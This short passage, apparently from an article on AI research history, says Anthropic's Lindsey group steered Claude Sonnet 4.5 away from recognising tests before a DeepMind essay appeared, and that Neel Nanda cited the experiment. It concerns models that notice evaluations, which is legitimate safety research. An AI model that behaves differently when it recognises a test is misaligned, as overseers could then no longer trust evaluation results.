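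Anthropic was not necessarily following DeepMind's example, although its announcement came a year after DeepMind's essay. Lindsey's group had steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from recognising tests before the essay appeared. Nanda began his talk on DeepMind's new approach with that experiment and listed it among the case studies that had influenced him.
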